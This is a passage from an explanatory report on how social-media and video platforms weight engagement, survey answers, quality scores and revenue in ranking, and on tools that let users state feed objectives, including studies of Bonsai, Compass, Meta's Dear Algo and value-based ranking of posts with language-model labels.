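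A change like this can affect good political posts as well as bad ones. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that news in general became less visible on Facebook. The company made other changes over those years too, so the comment and share weights may not be the main cause.

Researchers saw a similar trade-off when they hid all reshared posts from some Facebook users in 2020. According to Iyer, these users spent 64% more time on Facebook than the average American user, while the control group spent 73% more, so hiding reshares reduced time spent by about 5%. Users without reshares saw less political news and fewer posts from untrustworthy sources. They also knew somewhat less about the news, because people reshare reliable reporting as well as unreliable content.

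In 2022 Facebook used presses of the small "X" on posts, along with other negative feedback, to predict which posts a person would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so a platform that judged signals by volume would probably miss their value.

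### Quality scores and slow benefits

A platform can also reduce the influence of clicks by scoring the quality of items. Google pays people to rate web pages against written guidelines. YouTube predicts whether a video is "sensationalistic tabloid content". Facebook has looked at how much traffic a website gets from the rest of the web, since a site that is popular only on Facebook may be popular because of clickbait. Each score has its own weight in the ranking, so a low-quality item needs more predicted engagement to reach the same position.

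Facebook tested the value of these terms by removing some of them for a random group of users. The scores for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising, mattered most. After one month the group was more active on most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Three weeks later, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group.

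The delay may occur because people learn slowly. One disappointing link takes a few seconds and hardly affects whether someone opens the app the next day, but after hundreds of them the app seems less worth opening. This is a problem for companies that decide on launches after one or two weeks. If they had decided that early, Facebook would have dropped its quality terms and YouTube would have kept promoting tabloid videos.

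The published accounts don't give the size of Facebook's two-year decline, so outsiders can't tell how much the quality terms helped. The test may also understate their value, because publishers still had to satisfy the quality scores to reach users outside the test. Removing the scores for all users would have made clickbait more profitable.

Platforms can also base a quality score on who engages with an item. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be better than those that appealed to only one side. A platform can therefore give more weight to likes from people who usually disagree with each other, an approach known as bridging-based ranking. This still uses plentiful engagement data but reduces the reward for appealing to only one side.

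### How a few survey answers become a ranking signal

Quality scores are the same for every viewer. Survey answers can show what a particular person wants, but platforms have very few of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Kuaishou, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views. To rank videos, the platform needs a value for every candidate, so it has to predict nearly all the answers.

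In 2026, Meta explained how it does this for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. It picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It then weights the answers to correct for differences in who receives the survey and who responds. If frequent users respond four times as often as occasional ones, each answer from an occasional user should count four times as much. Meta then groups the answers into match or no match and trains a small model to predict which one a viewer would give.

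The inputs to this small model are mostly the main ranking model's predictions of engagement, such as likes, shares and watch time. The main model has already condensed a huge record of behaviour into these predictions, so the small one only has to learn how they relate to survey answers, which takes far less data. In effect, the survey answers determine how much each kind of engagement should count. If people often watch certain videos to the end and then say that the videos don't interest them, a long predicted watch time becomes weaker evidence of a match.

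Meta's earlier rule for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, so fewer than half of the videos it labelled as matches really were. Its recall was 45.4%, so it found fewer than half of the real matches. The new model raised precision to 63.2%, recall to 66.1%, and accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos were matches. The table shows the resulting counts for 1,000 videos.

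| | Old rule | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos labelled as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Correct labels among them | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |

Labelling every video "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The new model is much better, but more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

Meta then uses the predicted probability of a match as another input to the final ranking score, which modestly boosts videos with a high probability and moves down those with a low one. It also uses the predictions during retrieval to find more candidates that suit a person's interests. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%.

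Showing people posts that match their interests doesn't necessarily bring them back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked people on a large video platform how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The researchers, all at Meta, collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared this question with surveys about whether a video was "worth your time" or matched the person's interests. They showed the surveys after both skipped and watched videos.

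Knowing the answer to the new question raised the accuracy of predicting whether someone would return the next day from 78% to 83%. Neither of the other two questions improved accuracy significantly. These results don't contradict Meta's finding that its interest-match model improved retention, because that finding concerns the effect of changing the whole feed rather than how well one answer predicts one person's return.

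Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model on the answers, treating "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. They left out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. The result is a probability, p, that a given viewer would answer positively about a given video. It changes the ranking as follows:

new score = old score + boost − demotion

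boost = α if p is above 0.76, and otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p is below 0.38, and otherwise 0

The platform chooses α and β. With invented values of α = 0.10 and β = 0.50, the adjustments are:

| Predicted probability, p | Change to the score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 0.77 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.10 | −0.14 |

Videos in the middle range get no adjustment because the model's predictions for them are too uncertain. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of boosted videos would get a positive answer. The lower threshold is less reliable, with a target of 60% correct, so it makes sense for the demotion to start small and grow as p falls.

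In a 14-day test, this change increased sessions per user by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. That is 300 extra sessions per million, with a plausible range of 40 to 560. Complaints fell by more, with reported content down 1.36 and "not interested" feedback down 2.6, though Bakhshi and colleagues give these figures as percentages in one place and percentage points in another. They acknowledge that two weeks can't establish long-term value.

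The question's wording is also open to criticism because it asks whether people expect to return, not whether they would be glad to. Someone who can't stop watching a certain kind of video could honestly answer "very likely" while wishing the videos would disappear. A platform that wants to serve users' considered preferences would need to ask about them directly.

Kuaishou handles the shortage of survey answers differently. If one model learns from both behaviour and surveys, the behaviour data can overwhelm the few answers. Li and colleagues therefore added a small set of parameters that learns only from surveys, and blocked each kind of data from altering the other's parameters. They then trained the main model further towards ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. Because the survey answers change the main prediction, they need no separate term in the final score. In a seven-day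 test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and watch time by 0.56% and 0.46%. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so its model learns little about videos that people reject at once.

These predictions are weak for any single item. One workshop platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in real answers. They can still be useful when a platform chooses from many candidates. If both sets of values follow a bell curve and the platform keeps the top 10% of items by predicted answer, the real answers for those items will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean, so the feed as a whole will improve even though many individual choices will be wrong.

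Engagement went up in all three company tests, and survey ratings rose in the two that measured them, Reels and Kuaishou. The tests therefore don't show what happens when a company has to accept fewer clicks to make users happier. Companies also have little reason to publish tests that failed. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that some of their survey models were related to long-term retention and others were not.

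### Adding, capping and removing a revenue term

Ordinary posts on Facebook and X have no obvious revenue term in their scores. Services that sell something through the recommended content itself are more likely to include one. On the live-streaming service Twitch, viewers can pay for subscriptions and gifts that support a channel. Gu, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming*, describe how Twitch made spending one of five predicted actions in the score for each recommended channel:

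score = w₁ × P(short watch) + w₂ × P(long watch) + w₃ × P(chat) + w₄ × P(follow) + w₅ × P(spend)

Each P is the probability that the viewer takes that action. Spending is hard to predict because it is rare and often comes late. Viewers click on channels about 90 times as often as they follow them, and they pay even less often than they follow. They may watch for several weeks before subscribing. Twitch therefore counts any chat, follow or payment within 14 days of a recommendation as a success. A longer window would include more payments, but it would credit recommendations for some payments they did little to cause.

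Twitch uses different weights for two groups of viewers. For new and occasional viewers, it puts most of the weight on short watches and very little on anything else, including revenue. For regular viewers, it gives more weight to spending, chatting, following and long watches. The table shows the results of two 14-day tests. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| Change | Viewers | Revenue per user | Daily viewers |
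|---|---|---|---|
| Adding predictions of chat, follows and spending | New or occasional | −0.72% | +0.10%* |
| Adding predictions of chat, follows and spending | Regular | +0.56%* | +0.08%* |
| Using separate weights for each group | New or occasional | −0.66% | +0.15%* |
| Using separate weights for each group | Regular | +0.33% | −0.01% |

Twitch's results suggest that new viewers are more likely to come back when the ranking is designed mainly to help them find something to watch. The results don't show what would happen if Twitch removed the spending term for regular viewers, who bring in most of its revenue.

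Profit-aware recommenders also count how much the seller would earn from each purchase. A shop can multiply the predicted chance of a purchase by the profit on the item. An item with a $50 profit and a 1% chance of a sale would earn $0.50 on average, and one with a $4 profit and an 8% chance would earn $0.32. If the shop ranked items by this number alone, it would recommend the first, even though customers are eight times as likely to buy the second.

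A cap limits this effect. If the shop lets expected profit add no more than $0.30 to any item's score, the two items tie on profit, and the customer's likely interest decides between them. Twitch also capped revenue, but only when measuring its results, so that a few very high spenders wouldn't distort the average. Setting the weight to zero removes the term. Revenue would probably fall by less than the term seemed to contribute, because a viewer who finds a channel they enjoy may pay for it anyway.

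### What the change costs

A platform can express any of these changes as a price, meaning the revenue it gives up for each unit of another goal:

price = revenue lost ÷ gain in the other goal

The platform calculates it by testing several weights at the same time, each on a separate random group of users. The invented numbers below show revenue and satisfied sessions per 1,000 users as the weight on spending falls.

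| Weight on spending | Revenue | Satisfied sessions | Price of each extra satisfied session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 | 600 | – |
| 5 | $198 | 610 | $0.20 |
| 2 | $194 | 618 | $0.50 |
| 0 | $186 | 622 | $2.00 |

Removing the term completely costs $14 for 22 more satisfied sessions, an average of about $0.64 each, but the last step costs more per session than that. A company willing to pay up to $1 for each additional satisfied session should lower the weight only to 2.

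The real trade-off between revenue and other goals is much less certain. When Twitch used separate weights for new and occasional viewers, revenue per user fell 0.66% and daily viewers rose 0.15%, a loss of 4.4% of revenue for each 1% more daily viewers. But the fall in revenue was not statistically significant, so the true loss could be zero. In the earlier test, revenue and daily viewers both rose among regular viewers because the new models were better than the old ones. To measure the trade-off, a platform should compare different weights within the same system.

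Time spent is a rough substitute for revenue in a feed funded by advertising, since people who leave earlier see fewer ads. Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 cut time spent by 20% and uncivil content by almost half, so time spent fell by roughly 0.4% for each 1% reduction in uncivil content. The chronological feed also increased untrustworthy content, so it would have been counterproductive if the goal had been to reduce that.

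The measured loss in engagement also depends on how long the test runs. After three weeks, YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos appeared to reduce watch time by 0.5%. After three months, affected viewers were watching more than the holdout group.

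## Asking users what objective they want

Lowering the weight on clicks or spending changes everyone's feed in the same way. But one person may open an app to learn and another to relax, and the same weights are unlikely to suit both. To rank by each person's chosen objective, the platform first has to find out what it is. Asking is awkward because most people come to scroll, and a form would interrupt them.

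### Five ways to ask

A platform can offer a short menu of goals, provide sliders, let users describe what they want in a sentence, show them a list of interests to edit, or ask brief questions while they scroll. The table shows what each method might record for someone who wants to learn practical things in the evening and is tired of watching strangers argue.

| Method | What this person might enter | Effort | Main weakness |
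|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of goals | "Learning" | One tap | The right goal may be missing |
| Sliders | Learning 80, humour 20, arguments 0 | A minute, then trial and error | Few people can predict what a setting will do |
| Sentence | "Teach me to fix things and spare me the quarrels" | Some thought | Many wishes are hard to put into words |
| Editable list | Adds "bicycle repair", removes "local politics" | A few taps | It records topics and misses the purpose |
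| Questions while scrolling | Taps "fewer like this" on a clip of an argument | One tap, many times | It interrupts people, and the picture builds up slowly |

The editable list would work badly for this person. They object only to the arguments about local politics, but removing the topic would also remove a clear explanation of the council's budget.

A menu lets users state their objective directly. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier research tool, Locus, that asked people to choose a purpose for each session, such as learning or socialising. Locus particularly helped younger users pick content that matched their intentions. The drawback is that a user who chooses "learning" might want lectures but get quiz clips, because the choice doesn't specify which.

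Sliders let people express a compromise. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) mentions systems with sliders or filters for topics, political leaning and abstract values. But someone who moves a "learning" slider from 60 to 80 can't know whether this will replace two posts or twenty unless the app shows a preview.

Questions that users answer while scrolling require the least thought, but random surveys collect too few answers to reveal one person's objective. At Kuaishou's rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer less than once every 50 days. A platform that wants to know an individual's objective has to choose when to ask that person rather than survey at random.

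### A switch between two objectives

Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, built a film recommender with the smallest possible menu of objectives, a switch between two modes. They ran it for 53 days with 22 participants in six countries. Participants could switch at any time between ordinary personalised recommendations and a diversity mode, which drew 60% of its list from varied genres and 40% from the person's usual tastes. The system was federated, so each person's viewing history stayed on their device and the devices shared only updates to a common model.

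People clicked on 65.37% of the recommendations in the ordinary mode and 62.07% in the diversity mode. These figures are poor evidence for Slokom and Bellogin's conclusion that users prefer personalisation when they have a choice, because they measure how often people clicked in each mode, not which mode people chose or how long they kept it. Someone who turns on diversity may expect to reject more films and still be glad of the variety.

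The gap could also be due to chance. If the study's 1,867 recommendations were split evenly between the two modes, the margin of error on the gap would be about 4.4 percentage points, and an uneven split would make it wider.

Participants changed their settings 248 times, or about 11 times each, and rated their satisfaction with the system 3.93 out of 5 on average. This is encouraging, but the settings included display options as well as the objective, and people who volunteer to test user controls are probably more interested in settings than most people.

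### Bonsai: describing a feed in words

El Malki and colleagues wanted to know what people would ask for if they could describe a whole feed. They built Bonsai for Bluesky, an open social network that lets outsiders create feeds for its users.

In Bonsai, the user first writes a description. A language model turns it into a draft, with suggested sources and short statements of what to include or limit. The user edits the draft and gives each statement one of four priorities, "strongly preferred", "preferred", "shown less often" or "never shown". They then pick one of four presets, which determine how much relevance, recency and popularity count. Bonsai doesn't learn from the user's own clicks and likes.

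Fifteen Bluesky users, 14 of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days in summer 2025. The researchers interviewed them before and after. The users built 36 feeds, of which 20 combined several topics and 16 covered a single topic or hobby. The table shows what else they asked for.

| Type of instruction | Number of feeds |
|---|---|
| Formats, such as links to research papers | 23 |
| Kinds of source | 16 |
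| Content to remove or reduce | 15 |
| Language or place | 14 |
| Quality or popularity | 12 |
| How recent posts should be | 10 |
| Connection to people the user follows | 6 |

Even with a blank box, people mostly named topics and then added conditions. The instructions closest to an objective were about what to avoid. One participant asked Bonsai to leave out "outrage-farming content", repetitive posts and very political opinions. A platform that wants to learn people's objectives should probably ask what they want the feed to do for them, because asking what they want to see invites a list of topics.

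Bonsai followed users' instructions fairly well. Annotators checked posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds and judged 70% of the posts relevant. They judged 16% not relevant and said the user's instructions should have excluded another 7%.

Participants differed in how much work they were willing to do. Four put in considerable effort and thought it worthwhile. One of them spent five extra minutes adding specific accounts to a college sports feed and said this improved it dramatically. Five were content with their first feed and changed little. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one.

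Several participants were relieved that their behaviour no longer trained the feed. On most platforms, liking a post sends a message to its author and also influences what the ranking system shows the user. One participant enjoyed being able to like and reply without worrying about what would appear next. Others said they follow some colleagues out of politeness, and were glad to keep doing so without having to read all their posts.

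But ignoring behaviour completely can also frustrate users. One participant was happy with the political filter but annoyed that Bonsai couldn't learn from what they did, and admitted wanting more control while continuing "to be lazy". They suggested combining stated wishes with inferred ones.

The study had no comparison group. Bluesky's recommendations are also weaker than those of larger platforms, so a custom feed may have improved on them more easily than it would on YouTube's or Instagram's. Participants had also volunteered to build a feed, which most users never do.

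### Compass: asking during the scroll

Bonsai's users had to notice a problem, leave the feed and edit their instructions. Barua and colleagues tested whether people would say more if a system asked them questions instead. Their system, Compass, is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video section.

A user creates a preference by giving it a title and marking it "See More" or "Avoid". For example, someone might ask to see more scientific fun facts. Compass then drafts a description of which videos count. If it is uncertain whether a video about human culture matches, it asks whether the user wants more videos like that. If the user says yes, Compass widens the description to include culture.

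Compass also suggests preferences the user hasn't thought of. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It occasionally summarises what the user has been watching and how each preference has changed the feed. Users can set how often these messages appear.

Fifteen people took part in a 10-day study. Some used Compass, while a comparison group used a version in which they had to enter preferences and start each adjustment themselves.

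| Measure | Compass | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on wanted videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

An average of 0.14 equals about one refinement among seven people. Without prompts, almost nobody went back to their preferences, and some forgot that the tool existed. The similar usability scores suggest that the questions didn't make Compass annoying.

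The questions are harder to credit for the better feed, because Compass also steered YouTube automatically. It imitated engagement with videos the user wanted, and it inserted and removed videos directly. The comparison group had to start the steering by hand and did so fewer than twice each on average. Barua and colleagues attribute the better feeds largely to the automatic steering. Their study is good evidence that prompts get people to say more about what they want, but it doesn't show how much the extra answers improved the feed.

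### What Meta's tools let people say

By late 2026, Meta had put several controls of this kind into its apps. In February it launched Dear Algo on Threads, its text-based social network. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and anyone who reposts it gets the same change in theirs. Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me* explains that users can also see their active and expired requests and turn active ones off early.

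Instagram's Your Algorithm shows users the topics it predicts interest them most and lets them add or remove topics. It began with US users of Reels in December 2025, and by June 2026 it also covered the Explore page and the main feed. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reprints a 2026 text in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, explains why such a list has only recently become possible. Ranking systems place posts on a kind of map, with similar posts close together, but store the positions as numbers that people can't read. Language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words, such as "men's fashion".

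Facebook's version goes further. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that users can edit their topics or type a request to a chatbot, and that both the main feed and Reels respond immediately. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked. These buttons were previously called "Show more" and "Show less", according to a later update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Threads has a comparable tool, Your Algo. 24matins' *L'algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026) described the Facebook launch as extending a tool already available on Instagram and Threads.

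| Tool | What a user can say | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dear Algo (Threads) | A request in a public post | Three days |
| Your Algorithm (Instagram) | Topics to add or remove | Mosseri mentions no time limit |
| Your Algorithm (Facebook) | Topics, or a request in plain language | An added interest gets extra weight for a limited period |
| "Interested" and "Not interested" (Facebook) | A reaction to one post, sometimes with a reason | Temporary |

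The limited period for added interests on Facebook comes from Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*.

Meta describes these tools mainly as a way to choose topics. Its example of a Dear Algo request is for more posts about podcasts. A user could type "help me unwind" on Threads or Facebook, but the ranking may not be able to act on it. Mosseri wrote that Instagram was still working on requests for people, moods and types of content, so users there could not yet ask for a calmer feed. None of the tools offers learning or calm as a purpose for the whole feed.

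Another disadvantage of Dear Algo is that requests are public. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* points out that other users can see them, and that they may add to what Meta knows about a person after the three days are over. Asking for podcasts in public is harmless, but people may not want to ask publicly for fewer posts about alcohol or divorce.

### Why so few people use controls

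Most platforms at the industry workshop said only a few per cent of users use any control apart from following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research from 2022 in which between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed. According to internal Meta documents from the same year, disclosed in a court case, young users rarely change their settings and find it "overwhelming" to adjust notifications.

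Chat tools may not solve this. Some workshop participants hoped that a language model would let people express wishes too varied for a fixed set of buttons. Others doubted that users who won't press a button would write full sentences. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New Your Algorithm Controls For U.S. Reels Users* reported that Meta sees the feature mainly as reassurance, something people like to have even if they seldom use it.

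Satisfaction could explain some of the low use. Two of the Bonsai participants felt perfectly able to shape an ordinary feed through their likes and the "not interested" button. But satisfaction doesn't explain the comparison group in the Compass study, who hardly used their tool for changing the feed even though only about a fifth of it was what they wanted.

Another explanation is that people have learned not to expect much from controls. Mozilla's 2022 study *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers, using a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, the button sent YouTube one of YouTube's own feedback signals or, in the control group, nothing. Mozilla then compared how many similar videos YouTube recommended afterwards. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, but "Not interested"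 prevented only 11%. Someone who presses "Not interested" and then gets 89 unwanted videos instead of 100 will probably conclude that the button does nothing.

Bonsai participants had similar complaints in 2025. One had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to avoid politics and still saw political posts. Another said Bluesky kept showing posts they had asked to see less of. These are individual impressions, but they influence whether people bother to use a control again.

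Platforms can get considerably more people to use these controls. Some have introduced them when people join, prompted people at certain points in a session, or put the control on every post. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform increased participation as much as tenfold in this way. If 2% of users had been using the control, a tenfold increase would bring that to 20%, and most people would still not have stated an objective.

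Defaults can have an even larger effect. A 2021 internal Meta document compared two defaults for a setting that hides like counts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on.

In the second group, 65% of people turned like counts back on. If the two groups were otherwise alike, fewer than 1% of people cared enough to hide the counts, 65% cared enough to show them, and about 34% kept whichever setting they were given. The default therefore determines the setting for a large minority, but many of the rest will change a setting that they notice and dislike.

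### Defaults, prompts and changes of mind

If a platform made "learning" the default objective, many people would keep it without wanting it, and the platform could then claim they had chosen it. It would be more honest to show a short menu once, with nothing preselected and "no particular goal" among the options. People who skip the menu should get the ordinary ranking, ideally one that already uses quality scores and survey answers. The platform should also record whether each person picked their objective or just kept the one they were given, because only a deliberate choice is good evidence of what they want.

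The best time to ask users about their objective is probably the start of a session, before the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model takes over. Questions about individual posts have to come later. Compass suggests asking them when the system can't tell whether an item fits the objective, and when someone dislikes a video after watching several of the same kind. Users should be able to make the questions less frequent or turn them off.

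How long a request should last depends on what it is about. Three days suits an interest in a football tournament, but someone who wanted a calmer feed all year would have to renew a three-day request about 120 times. But people forget permanent settings, and their goals change. A topic could therefore expire after a few days, while an objective could stay active and the user could review it every month or so. The review needs only keep, change and stop buttons. If a request lapses without notice, the user may blame the platform for ignoring it.

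The platform's decision is harder when a user's behaviour contradicts the objective they chose. Someone who chose learning and then watches comedy for an hour may have changed their mind, or they may be doing what they hoped the setting would prevent. The platform can't tell which from viewing data, so it should keep the objective in place and ask about it at the start of the next session. If it quietly adjusted the objective to match the comedy, it would be ranking by engagement again.

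Users also need to be able to cancel an objective immediately. Dear Algo's list of active and expired requests is a good model, because users can see what is affecting their feed and end it. Some people might want to make it harder for themselves to abandon an objective, for instance by having any change take effect the next morning. Platforms could offer this delay as an option, but imposing it would overrule their users.

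People should be able to see the result of whatever they choose. Compass shows users how many matching videos a preference has brought in over the past 48 hours. Participants in the Bonsai study wanted more detail, such as which source a post came from and which instruction had let it through. Without that information, one participant couldn't tell which sources to remove and which to boost.

A chosen objective should normally affect only the feed of the person who chose it. Cunningham and colleagues note that some users report or block posts strategically to change what others see, and platforms have responded by capping the influence of such signals. Users have little to gain from lying about their objective if it affects only their own feed.

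### Vague, conflicting and harmful requests

Many people can't describe what they want. One Bonsai participant found it very hard to define their sense of humour. Another kept seeing posts that recommended software tools and disliked them, but couldn't explain why, since the posts weren't quite advertisements. Some participants wanted to give examples of posts they liked or disliked instead. If a user asks for "better posts", the platform could show six varied posts, ask which ones are better, and then draft a description of what the user wants, which the user can correct. Two or three rounds of this would probably work better than asking for a longer description.

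A request can also be clear but impossible to carry out. One participant asked Bonsai for local people and for new accounts followed by people they already followed. Bonsai had no location data and couldn't search the participant's network, but it suggested content anyway. The resulting feed was full of strangers and felt overwhelming. A system should tell users which part of a request it can't meet, because they will otherwise assume that it tried and did badly.

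A user's preferences can conflict even within a single sentence. One participant wanted trustworthy, neutral sources but allowed a little liberal bias and ruled out conservative outlets, which no feed can satisfy literally. Bonsai's priorities partly resolve this by removing anything marked "never shown" before weighing the remaining preferences. Excluding conservative outlets would then take precedence over neutrality, and the platform should tell the user so. When a user has two broad objectives, such as learning and relaxing, it may be simpler to ask when each should apply, since they might want to learn on the train and relax at night.

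Some participants were uneasy about their own wishes. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. Others worried about creating an echo chamber. A platform can reduce that risk by treating tone and viewpoint separately, as Milli and colleagues did when they used hostility only to break ties. If a user asks for a calmer feed, the platform should likewise demote insults from every side.

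Users may also choose harmful objectives, and following those choices may be wrong. A platform's rules on prohibited material should apply whatever objective someone picks, so the choice can reorder permitted posts but not restore removed ones. The difficult cases involve material that is harmless to most people. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many viewers but not for someone with an eating disorder. If that person asks for a feed about losing weight, a platform that follows the request may well make them ill.

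Refusing every such request would be a mistake, since most people who ask for diet videos have ordinary reasons. A platform could accept the objective but limit how much of the feed it can fill. A change to YouTube's recommender set a precedent by aiming to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it, instead of lowering the average for everyone. The limit would apply to how much a person sees, so the platform wouldn't need to diagnose anyone. The platform should tell people that the limit exists and keep their requests private and out of ad targeting, because a request like "help me stop gambling" would be as useful to a casino as it is to the recommender.

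## Scoring each item against the chosen objective

Once a user has chosen an objective, the platform has to score every candidate item on how well it serves that objective. Suppose the objective is "help me understand other views". The candidates might include a taunt aimed at people who oppose a new cycle lane, a shopkeeper's explanation for opposing it, and a guide to repairing a bicycle. The shopkeeper's post should get the highest score, although the taunt would probably attract more replies.

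A platform can produce such a score in three main ways. It can label every post for fixed attributes, such as respectfulness. It can have a language model compare each post with the user's own words. Or it can train a model that needs less compute to imitate the language model's ratings. The methods differ in how much work they require and when they require it.

| Method | Work for each new post | Work for each new request |
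|---|---|---|
| Fixed attributes | Label the post once, for all users | Change the weights on the labels |
| Language-model judging | None | Run the language model on every candidate |
| Imitation model | Convert the post into a list of numbers once | Convert the request into a list of numbers, then multiply |

### Fixed attributes

A classifier is a model that assigns labels or scores to items. In *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness*, Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024) tested three classifiers built at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. One was designed to identify constructive comments, which make specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect. Another was designed to identify curiosity, such as a question that tries to clarify somebody's position, and the third to identify personal stories.

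The researchers showed 460 American news readers ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide. Some readers saw comments in the newspaper's own order, and others saw the comments that scored highest on one attribute. For the political piece, the average rating for informativeness rose from 2.13 with the newspaper's order to 2.65 with curious comments and 2.69 with constructive ones. Personal stories made no significant difference for the political piece, but they made the restaurant comments seem more informative. Some readers of the restaurant guide complained that the curious comments gave no information. A platform would therefore need to check each attribute for each subject.

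*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers a much larger set of attributes. The researchers collected 145 values from six published lists, including general human values and qualities that people want from online communities. They removed those that a single post can't express and merged those that usually appeared together, which left 78. Their browser extension for X lets users give each value a weight from −1 to 1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then labels each post 0 if a value is absent, 1 if weakly present and 2 if strongly present. The objective score is the weighted sum of these labels. The invented labels below show how this might work for someone who wants to understand other views.

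| Post | Broadminded (weight 1) | Informative (weight 0.5) | Offensive (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunt | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Shopkeeper's explanation | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Repair guide | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The order is right, but a thoughtful post in favour of the cycle lane would also score 2, even if the user already agrees with it. The labels describe only the post, so they can't show which views are "other" for a given reader.

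Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 of the values by having five people label 30 posts for each. The model agreed with the people's average on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for "restraint" to 100% for "biological and physiological needs". The model's average error on the three-point scale was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for one person measured against the other four.

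These averages hide a weakness that matters for an objective such as learning. For "knowledge, informativeness", the published figures imply that the model correctly labelled 19 of the 20 posts that people considered informative, but also labelled 7 of the other 10 as informative. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% if it had labelled every post informative. Ten posts are too few to measure the false-alarm rate precisely. False alarms matter more in a real feed, where posts that lack a given value may be far more common than in this sample, which the researchers deliberately balanced.

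In interviews, 10 of 12 users preferred the full library to a single list of values. A further experiment with 257 people suggests why. People with only one list gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they found more specific values that suited them better. The experiment measured which values people chose, not whether they liked the resulting feed more than X's.

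### Can people recognise the values they chose?

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such choices noticeably change a feed. It used the same standard list of 19 human values as the later study of X's feed by Epstein and colleagues. GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and users could give each value a weight between −1 and 1. A post with the top score for caring gains 6 points for a user who weights caring at 1 and loses 6 for a user who weights it at −1.

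A score of 0 can mean either that a value is absent from a post or that the post contradicts it. A post that mocks tolerance therefore gets the same tolerance score as an unrelated post, and raising the weight on tolerance won't rank it below the unrelated one. A scale with negative scores for posts that contradict a value would avoid this.

In the first study, 141 X users compared two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They identified it 89.7% of the time when the value was caring, but only 47.1% when it was avoiding upsetting other people.

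In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves. Those who changed one value later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several did so 61.5% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they truly recognised their feed in about 45% and 23% of comparisons. Giving users 19 sliders may therefore produce changes that most of them can't see. The study's recognition rates also don't show whether people preferred their feed, since someone could recognise a feed full of posts about caring and still find it dull.

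### Judging items against the user's own words

A language model can score items directly against a request such as "help me understand other views", so the platform doesn't have to translate the request into a fixed list of attributes. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built for Bluesky. It uses a language model to identify relevant posts and rate them based on a written description of the feed.

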